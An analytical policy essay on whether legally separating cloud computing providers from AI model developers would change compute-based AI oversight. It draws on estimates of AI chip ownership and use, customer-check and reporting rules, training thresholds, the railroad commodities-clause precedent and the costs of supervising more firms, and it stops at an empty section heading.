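# Separating cloud computing from AI development: effects on compute-based oversight

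## Oversight through computing power, and the proposal to split clouds from model developers

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments can oversee AI development partly by monitoring the specialised chips that supply compute, because the most advanced models need so much of it and so few companies own enough of the chips. Policy researchers call this approach compute governance. Some competition reformers want to bar cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity, from also developing AI models. Their main concern is market power, but such a rule would also change which companies own the chips, which use them and which can monitor the users. This raises the questions of whether the split would increase the number of firms that regulators must supervise and that must be verified under treaties, and whether a cloud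 company with no stake in its customers' models would check and report on them more impartially.

### Why compute offers a point of control

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and researchers have found that performance on the training task improves predictably as the amount of arithmetic grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Developers have therefore kept buying more computing power, or compute. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) puts the increase for leading systems at a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Running a finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*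 (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. Heim and colleagues point out that nobody can buy or run the tens of thousands of advanced chips needed for a large training run without being noticed. Governments can withhold chips far more easily than algorithms, and chips and their operations are easy to count. Supply is also concentrated. A few companies dominate chip design and manufacture, and Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator watching only the largest training runs would miss some highly capable models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute.

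### Owning, operating and using chips

A developer can get compute by building its own data centers, renting from a cloud or using a parent company's. xAI built its own before SpaceX acquired it, and Epoch AI describes it as the only major stand-alone developer of that time to own most of the compute it used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google DeepMind uses its parent's compute, but Google rents a large portion of that compute to other firms or assigns it to other internal uses (Epoch AI, 2026).

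Renting also divides roles that one company might otherwise combine. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The Decoder reported that Crusoe, a data center developer, would operate the facility and that Oracle would lease it for 15 years. A regulator could therefore supervise Oracle, Crusoe, OpenAI or all three, depending on whether the law applies to the chips, the buildings or the models. Crusoe is also working on two more buildings next door for Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of OpenAI in March 2026, according to O'Brien (2026), *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*.

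Here, a compute holder is a company or state that owns or controls frontier-scale AI chips, whether or not it develops models. A compute user is a developer that trains or runs models on chips it owns or rents. At Abilene, Oracle is the holder and OpenAI is the user. Some cases are harder to classify. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds and rents it on to its own customers, which puts two companies between the developer and the owner of the chips. Outside investors share ownership of some data centers. Epoch AI attributes chips to companies without strict legal criteria, which limits the precision of its ownership counts.

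Chips also differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The common unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Abilene comes to about 1.02 million H100-equivalents.

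### Hyperscalers, neoclouds, integrated firms and neutral clouds

A cloud provider rents computing capacity to others over a network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of that market, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) treats this concentration as a main reason for regulating the market. The three are also among the largest data center owners, known as hyperscalers. Most lists of hyperscalers also include Meta, and some include Oracle.

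A neocloud is a newer cloud provider that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best-known example. Many neoclouds began in cryptocurrency mining. Built In's *AI's Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush* counts more than 100 worldwide, about ten of which have had significant success in the United States.

An integrated firm both holds frontier compute and develops AI models. Google is the clearest case, since it designs AI chips, rents out computing capacity and develops the Gemini models. This category overlaps with the others and includes companies that a split between clouds and developers would not affect. Meta, for instance, owns a huge amount of compute and trains its own models, but as of spring 2026 Epoch AI recorded no cloud division there, so a law against combining the two businesses would not require Meta to separate anything. A company could come under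 such a law later if it started renting out capacity. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's successor, has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google.

A neutral cloud develops no models and owns no stake in a company that does. An undisputed example is hard to name. Neoclouds are the natural candidates, but whether one qualifies depends on its shareholdings, which data on chip ownership do not show. Even a cloud that owns no part of any developer can have a shareholder with a large financial interest in one. Ramzanali's later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, notes that Nvidia had invested in CoreWeave and was becoming one of the largest investors in OpenAI, a CoreWeave customer.

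### Customer checks, reports and thresholds

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty obliges a company to verify and record who its customers are. It is modelled on banking, where such checks help keep criminals out of the financial system. Applied to clouds, the duty would make it harder to rent large amounts of compute anonymously for cyberattacks or unauthorised training. The US Commerce Department proposed a version in 2024. Heim and colleagues would confine it to direct purchasers of large amounts of AI compute, so ordinary cloud customers would lose almost no privacy. A customer's identity does not reveal what the customer is training, but a cloud also records how many chips each customer uses, of what type and for how long.

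A reporting duty on cloud providers requires them to tell the authorities about specified customers or uses. Legislators can also require developers to report on their own models. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. A duty on cloud providers differs in that one company reports on another's conduct. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, supports that arrangement on the grounds that providers can keep records for policymakers, verify what customers do and act against violators. It also argues that providers can verify this largely from non-confidential information they already have, which is enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate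 how much compute a job has used.

A training-compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty begins. It exempts small developers, and regulators can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, deliberately above what any developer had then used for a model. The EU set a lower threshold of 10^25, which Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that three or four existing systems had crossed. These thresholds quickly become outdated. Epoch AI puts the peak rate of the Abilene campus at about 2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, at which the whole site would pass 10^26 in under 14 hours. Training runs achieve only part of the peak rate, so a few days is more realistic.

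Regulators can also set a threshold on a data center's capacity, which is a rate, whereas training compute is a total that builds up over a run. US export controls measure capacity in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A November 2026 rule uses this measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop foreign customers from getting around chip controls by renting access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP provided to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. An H100 has a TPP of nearly 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

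### Structural separation and the railroad precedent

Structural separation forbids one company from owning two specified lines of business, in this case renting out compute and developing AI models. The main alternative is a nondiscrimination duty, which lets an integrated company keep both businesses but requires it to serve similarly placed customers on equal terms. Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, argues that separation is easier to administer because officials need not keep watching how the company treats its rivals. Experience with railroads suggests that this advantage is smaller than it looks.

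By 1900 six firms owned 90% of US anthracite, a hard coal, and railroads controlled both the coal and the tracks. Independent mining companies complained that the railroads would not give them enough cars to get their coal to market. Congress responded in the Hepburn Act of 1906 with a provision that became known as the commodities clause. It barred railroads from carrying across state lines any article that they had mined or made, or in which they had "any interest, direct or indirect". Timber and goods that the railroads needed for their own operations were exempt.

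*Why the Cloud Needs Competition* overstates what this clause achieved when it cites it as a case of separating railroads from the ownership of coal mines. The government argued that railroads had to give up their coal properties, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1909. The Court held that a railroad could mine coal and then carry it if it had sold the coal in good faith before the journey began. A railroad could also carry coal for a genuine mining company in which it held shares.

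The Court then spent a decade deciding what "genuine" meant. In 1911 it ruled against a railroad that had used its shares to run a coal company as if it were a department. In a 1915 case, a railroad had spun off its coal business, but the Court found that the two were not dealing at arm's length. The railroad's vice president was president of the coal company, the two shared directors and an office building, and the railroad dictated the terms of their contract. By the 1920s a railroad could hold shares in a coal company, but any unity of control broke the law. Khan records doubts about whether the clause worked even then, since railroads continued to dominate coal, and notes that some of the blame went to J.P. Morgan and other banks with interests in both industries. Drafters of a law for clouds would immediately face the same difficulty, because they would have to decide whether a stake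 like Microsoft's in OpenAI counts as owning a model developer.

### The two questions

The first question is whether separation would give overseers more to monitor, and the answer depends on whether they count companies, data centers, or chips. Suppose Google had to spin off its cloud business, and the new company took all the AI chips while Google kept its AI lab. There would be two firms instead of one, but the number of compute holders would stay the same because the lab would rent its compute. If Google instead divided the chips between the two companies, there would be two holders. Neither arrangement would add a data center or a chip on the day of the split, but both numbers might grow later if a lab that had lost access to its parent's chips decided to build its own computing capacity, or if competition drew new clouds into the market. A regulator who audits companies could therefore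 face more work while an inspector who visits data centers faced no more than before. Under a treaty that tracked individual chips, only the ownership records might change.

On the second question, a cloud acts impartially if it applies the same checks to similarly placed customers and reports the same conduct whoever is responsible. An integrated firm has reasons to overlook violations by a developer in which it holds shares and to report a rival too quickly. Its own lab is a harder case, because KYC duties apply to customers, and an in-house lab is not a customer unless the law treats it as one. Separation would remove these motives and make the lab an ordinary customer, but the cloud would still have an interest in keeping its rental income. Abilene cost an estimated $31.2 billion and serves a single developer, and any owner in that position would hesitate to report its tenant, even without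 shares in it. A neutral cloud could also apply the same inadequate checks to every customer.

No government appears to have separated cloud computing from AI development by law, so nobody can yet settle either question by comparing a cloud before and after a split. Saxena (2026) reported in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, on December 4, that Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle, had put forward a framework modelled on the 1933 law that divided commercial from investment banking. It remains a proposal. As Hendrix (2026) recounts in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, US courts have found Google to be an illegal monopolist in search and in advertising technology, but neither judge broke up the company. Britain's competition authority has pressed Amazon and Microsoft to make it easier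 for customers to change clouds, a much milder remedy than a split, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*.

The evidence is therefore indirect. For the first question, it comes from data on who owns and uses chips, theoretical work on why having few holders should help, the wording of the separation proposals, and researchers' designs for verifying AI treaties. For the second, it comes from technical studies of what a cloud can observe, existing laws on customer checks, and the behaviour of gatekeepers, which are private firms that can prevent or expose their customers' violations. Some cases of that behaviour involve clouds, but the field experiments come from other industries.

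## Who owns and who uses frontier computing power: the measurements

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so the ownership figures are estimates, the most detailed of which come from Epoch AI. It estimates that the five largest owners, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of them supplied by Google's own TPU chips. Amazon has about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, as longform.social reports from the same data. Subtracting these four companies' holdings from 71% of a world total of about 20 million leaves roughly 3.4 million for Microsoft.

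All of these companies except Oracle develop large models, although Epoch AI considers the labs at Google and Meta much more advanced than those at Microsoft and Amazon. Five integrated firms, these four and xAI, together owned a little over two-thirds of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

That date was almost a year ago. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final, and its *AI chips* page, which lists releases up to late November 2026, has no later ownership estimate. The stock of chips has grown a great deal since then. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, half the computing power of Google's whole TPU fleet at the end of 2025.

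The 71% figure is also less certain than the upward trend. In an earlier version of the same series, Epoch AI estimated the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Both versions show a rise of seven or eight percentage points.

### How the ownership estimates work

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each company sold from the company's revenue and estimated average prices, then divides the chips among buyers. This division is simple for the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, because Epoch AI assumes that the designer owns them. Most of the uncertainty comes from Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute and which reports its sales by type of customer.

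Nvidia has said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI averaged financial analysts' estimates of each customer's share for 2024 and got about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google. It then compared the spending these shares imply with each company's total capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending would have gone to Nvidia, even though Meta was investing heavily in AI that year. Epoch AI considered this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%.

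Hyperscalers' share of revenue slightly understates their share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less per chip. Suppose hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d* on a full price of 1. They pay 1 − *d* per chip, while the average price across all buyers is 1 − *hd*, so each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at about half and *d* between 5% and 10%, this factor is between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch AI increases the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

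Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, so the shares for the rest of 2025 are extrapolations that fit Nvidia's published totals. Oracle's share is the weakest estimate because only one firm had estimated its purchases, and only for 2024. A share of 7–8% means that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. As a rough check, about half that number were installed at Abilene by September, a plausible proportion for Oracle's largest project of the year.

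Epoch AI explains that the dataset covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so it omits those that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. The totals also exclude Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Timing causes a further error, because most chips enter the count when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

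### What the leading developers use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference. The table gives the medians and 90% ranges and lists the main owners of the chips. Its last column includes suppliers that each developer has added since.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
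|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave; later deals with Google and Amazon |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google; in 2026 also SpaceX, CoreWeave and Microsoft |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta; since late 2025 also Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
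| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation at that time, assuming that a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use. That would mean the five developers used just under 40% of the world's working AI compute. If it takes two quarters, the total in operation falls to about 12 million and their share rises to about half. The rest probably goes to smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as social media recommendation systems.

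OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of the five developers' total, and other companies owned virtually all of that compute. So in a large part of the market, one company already owns the chips and another develops the model. This is still far from structural separation, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply much of that compute, develop their own models and hold stakes in Anthropic.

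The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts those figures into chips, using the mix of chip models Nvidia sold each year and the power each one needs. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

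The figure for Anthropic depends heavily on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for the Google and Amazon chips that make up much of its fleet. Amazon's Indiana campus offers some independent support for a high figure. That campus alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was probably its only or main user.

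It is hard to tell how much of Google's and Meta's computing power their AI labs use. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers but also runs Gemini for businesses. Google DeepMind shares the other half with products such as search and advertising. So an overseer who knew how many chips Google owned would still not know how many were available to train its next model.

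When a developer's models run on another company's cloud service, either company could be counted as the user of that compute. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and the chips it uses for this could equal a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for the compute and may not be able to move it to research. It includes the equivalent compute for Anthropic, about 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic does pay for it. A law that applied to compute users would also have to specify whether Microsoft or OpenAI was responsible for those chips.

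### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's suppliers are the best documented because it had to describe them to investors before selling shares to the public. According to the version of its prospectus filed on 2 November 2026, Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion at Google, $110 billion at Amazon and $44.9 billion at Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, although it can cancel any block that Microsoft fails to deliver. The Google and Microsoft contracts run to 2033 and the Amazon contract to 2036. Google is also due to supply further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, for an estimated $125–150 billion.

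The three minimums total $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had then committed to compute and infrastructure. A further amendment on 10 November put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic is therefore likely to remain a large customer of three integrated firms into the 2030s unless a law prevents it.

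Anthropic's compute suppliers are also its competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that these suppliers could put their own need for compute first, and could learn about its business from the capacity it uses. The company has written software that moves work between different clouds and types of chip, partly to avoid depending on any one of them. This helps Anthropic in negotiations, but also means that no single cloud provider sees all of its work.

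### SpaceX becomes a supplier

At the end of 2025, xAI used most of the compute it owned. By May 2026, its new parent, SpaceX, was renting much of it out. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the two Colossus data centers in Memphis. Bloomberg (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The two sites together had about 550,000 at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 was more than half of what SpaceX's developers had been able to use there, although SpaceX was also expanding Colossus 2.

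Forlini reports that the May agreements and further deals up to October gave Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029. Google also rents from SpaceX, even though it owns more AI compute than any other company.

These arrangements can change quickly, since either side could end the May agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX acquired xAI and kept Colossus 1, but a different developer was now using the chips. A regulator that recorded only the site's owner would have seen almost no change in 2026. Annual reports from owners would not be enough to track a change of developer like this one.

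### Developers' plans to own data centers

Anthropic is also trying to rely less on cloud providers. Around the end of September 2026 it began signing leases and purchase commitments for a programme called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to take a growing share of its compute spending. Its partners will find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them. Forlini puts the payments at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The prospectus still names Google and Amazon as possible sources of financing, for $20 billion and $15 billion respectively.

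Anthropic might not own the chips under these leases. If it controls them, it becomes a compute holder in the sense used here, but a law that defined holders by legal title would not cover it. Outright purchases are also likely. Broadcom planned to sell TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic, and Epoch AI expects to reconsider its practice of assigning every TPU to Google. OpenAI is reportedly interested in owning compute too. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes the labs as becoming hyperscalers. That seems to describe the largest developers' plans accurately, though not their holdings at the end of 2025.

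### The smaller clouds

CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that it held about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips that did not yet have electricity. The estimate has an unusually narrow range because CoreWeave is a listed company that publishes figures on its chips and power capacity.

Little is known about the neoclouds smaller than CoreWeave, including how many there are. Epoch AI says there are at least dozens, while Built In counted more than 100. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is also true when size is measured in H100-equivalents, those 15 companies had fewer than 57,000 each on average.

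This fleet of 57,000 is tiny compared with Google's 5 million, but it is enough for a large training run. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak. At that rate, 57,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the former US executive order, in about ten days. At a third of the peak rate, they would need about a month. The neocloud would have to put all its chips on one job to do this, and few could do so while serving other customers. Even so, an overseer who wanted to catch every run above 10^26 operations could not safely ignore such firms.

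Smaller owners together hold roughly a quarter of the computing power Nvidia has sold. The five hyperscalers own around 60%, and xAI, CoreWeave and the other owners that Epoch AI tracks own the rest. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the smaller owners' share is over 3 million. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of that share.

That is hard to reconcile with CoreWeave's comparison unless much of the remainder belongs to neoclouds outside the United States and Europe, or to many very small ones. Some of it probably belongs to projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", in which a government promotes national computing capacity but a company usually owns it. These projects accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and many of the owners are neoclouds.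 Other owners are not cloud companies, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

### China's share

Estimates of China's share of frontier computing power range from about 5% to 15%, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, weighted by computing power, and that this share had been falling. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock and would raise China's share to about 8%. At the top of the range, China would have obtained more compute through smuggling than from legal purchases and domestic production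 combined.

Customs records give a slightly higher result. Using these records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The estimate counts chips by location, regardless of who owns them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) looked only at large clusters and found 15% of their performance in China and about 75% in the United States. Coverage of Chinese clusters is poor, and the Federal Reserve (2026) advises readers to treat data on them as lower bounds.

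All of these figures are national totals, so they do not show whether five companies or fifty own the Chinese chips, or how many holders a treaty would have to cover. As an indication of scale at individual sites, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

### Whether the number of holders is rising

Total compute is growing so fast that small owners can acquire enough chips for frontier training even as they lose market share. The five largest owners' growing share therefore does not mean that overseers have fewer companies to watch. CoreWeave had 53,000 chips at the end of 2023 and about 520,000 two years later. OpenAI was using about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, when it was already a leading developer. By the end of 2025, at least eight companies each owned more than that: the five hyperscalers,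 CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla. There were probably others among the neoclouds and in China, but Epoch AI does not break those groups down by company.

Fewer companies meet the threshold if it rises with the frontier. Only five companies owned as much as 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and all were hyperscalers. The number of holders therefore depends on whether a regulator cares about the largest possible training run or any run above a fixed size. A fixed threshold covers more companies every year, even if nobody breaks up a cloud company. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

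Ownership may also be spreading. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue and that revenue from its other customers was growing faster. Earlier in 2025, the large clouds, excluding Meta, had made up about half. In response, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the five companies' combined share for that quarter to 53%. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, and these are shares of new Nvidia sales, so they could fall while the companies' share of all AI compute held steady or grew.

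Use of compute seems to be becoming more concentrated, even as more companies own chips. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the two developers used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they began at 20% and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world's, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast.

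Ownership data also provide little information about who runs the buildings. According to longform.social, Synergy Research Group found that 60% of all hyperscale capacity, including non-AI capacity, was in data centers that hyperscalers had built and owned. For much of the rest, an inspector might have to deal with a landlord or operator that isn't included in any count of chip owners.

The most important gap for the debate over separation is the lack of a baseline. SpaceX became a cloud provider and Anthropic began leasing its own data centers without any law prompting them to. If the number of holders of computing power rose after a split, researchers would have to estimate how much of the increase would have happened anyway, and current data on smaller owners are too limited for that.

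## Why a small number of holders is thought to make oversight easier, and the objections

Growth in the number of compute holders is a problem for overseers only if oversight works better with few holders. The fullest argument for overseeing AI through compute is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), whose 19 authors worked at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The paper identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled staff. Only one concerns the number of firms, and it applies more to chip makers than to cloud providers.

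### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable partly because frontier data centers need a lot of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellite images show most large data centers, although an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site. The images do not show which models a data center trains, so a regulator would still need reports from the owner.

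Compute is also excludable, since whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can control a published algorithm this way, because anyone can copy it almost for free. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Third, compute is quantifiable, whereas nobody has a good measure of research talent.

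The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain, which takes newcomers years and billions of dollars to join. This strengthens the other three properties because a regulator can learn about chips from a few sellers, and a buyer refused by one seller has few others to try. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate data, algorithms and talent high on none. These ratings are judgments, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that policies based on such properties assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

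Proponents argue that a regulator does better to act before or during training, because copies of a trained model can run on far less hardware than training required and can spread through release or theft. Before that happens, they say, the regulator can reach every developer that matters through the handful of firms that make or own the chips, since those firms can count chips, report large users and refuse service.

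### Chip makers and clouds

Concentration is greatest among chip makers. Sastry and colleagues report that only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the leading chip factories depend on. TSMC had about 90% of contract production of chips at 10 nanometres and below in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center GPUs, the main type of AI chip. The cloud market is less concentrated, with the three largest providers together holding about two-thirds of it.

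A law that separated cloud providers from AI developers would leave ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as they are, unless it also covered Nvidia's investments in both kinds of company. Oversight that works through chip makers would therefore survive. Examples include export controls and a register in which makers and resellers record every transfer of advanced chips, so that officials know how much compute each company holds. A split could affect the methods that work through cloud providers, such as customer checks, usage reports and refusal of service.

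Google is an awkward case because it designs its own AI chips. A law would have to determine whether the design business went with the cloud or stayed with the lab. Such cases may become more common, since vertical integration and cross-shareholding are growing across the AI compute supply chain, according to the OECD.

In *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua write about competition law and value the physical nature of compute partly because it makes companies easier to divide. An authority can transfer a data center from one firm to another, but transferred employees may resign. In a later version of the argument, also titled *Compute and Antitrust* (2023), Belfield gives the example of splitting a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centers, adjusted for quality. That would add a compute holder, whereas moving a lab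 out of a cloud company would not necessarily do so. The physical nature that makes compute easy to supervise when few companies hold it therefore also makes it easy to divide among more companies.

Like Khan, Belfield treats the burden of monitoring as a drawback of promises of good behaviour. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, whose chip technology Nvidia's rivals also license, it offered to keep Arm a neutral supplier. The European Commission found the offer inadequate. One of its concerns was that the rivals would stop sharing sensitive information with a company Nvidia owned. Nvidia eventually abandoned the deal, which US and British authorities had also opposed. Separation can thus reduce the work of supervising each firm, even if it increases the number of firms.

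### The cost of supervising more firms

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, report a view among AI safety researchers that a small number of model developers is easier to monitor. This view is about compute users, but the most obvious reason for it, cost, applies equally to holders. Some costs of supervising a firm hardly depend on its size. Staff have to learn its systems, auditors have to visit and lawyers have to negotiate access to records. If the regulator has a budget *B* and a fixed cost *F* for each of *n* firms, it has an average of *B*/*n* − *F* left to spend on scrutinising each one.

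As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator can pay for 100 staff-years of work and each firm takes up 4 of them before any real scrutiny begins.

| Firms supervised | Fixed costs (staff-years) | Left for scrutiny | Scrutiny per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | 6 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 1 |

Going from five firms to ten cuts the scrutiny of each firm by more than 60%. That figure overstates the harm if the ten firms together hold the same chips as the five did. Each firm is then half the size on average, so scrutiny per chip falls by only a quarter, and another 20 staff-years would restore it.

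Liberty Street Economics (2016), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that a bank twice the size of another, but otherwise similar, received 62% more supervisory hours. If the same pattern held after a break-up, supervising two halves of a bank would take about 23% more hours than the whole bank did, and ten equal parts would take about twice as many hours as the whole.

These hours are what supervisors chose to spend, which may differ from what equally close scrutiny would require. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used a model of Federal Reserve supervisors' working hours to distinguish the two. They found large economies of scale, but also found that supervisors gave disproportionate weight to larger banks. The 23% is therefore probably too low an estimate of the work needed to examine both halves as closely as the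 original bank.

Less scrutiny also seems to do harm. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks that are not among the largest in their own districts. It associates 20% more supervisory hours with 9–10% lower risk, measured by earnings volatility. Concentrating on the largest firms does not fully solve the problem, since Eisenbach and colleagues found that average risk across all banks rose when supervisors moved resources to larger banks after 2008.

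Splitting a cloud from a lab, unlike halving a bank, produces two different businesses, so the regulator's staff would not have to learn everything twice. The cost of staff would also be small by the industry's standards. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX would raise $15 million a year, enough for 60 staff at $250,000 each. Finding 60 people who understand frontier training might be harder than paying them, since AI companies want to hire the same people.

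Firms also face fixed compliance costs, which Vipra and Korinek warn large companies can bear more easily than small ones. Heavy oversight could therefore drive small cloud providers out of the market while competition authorities are trying to bring new ones in.

### What a few large firms can do to their regulator

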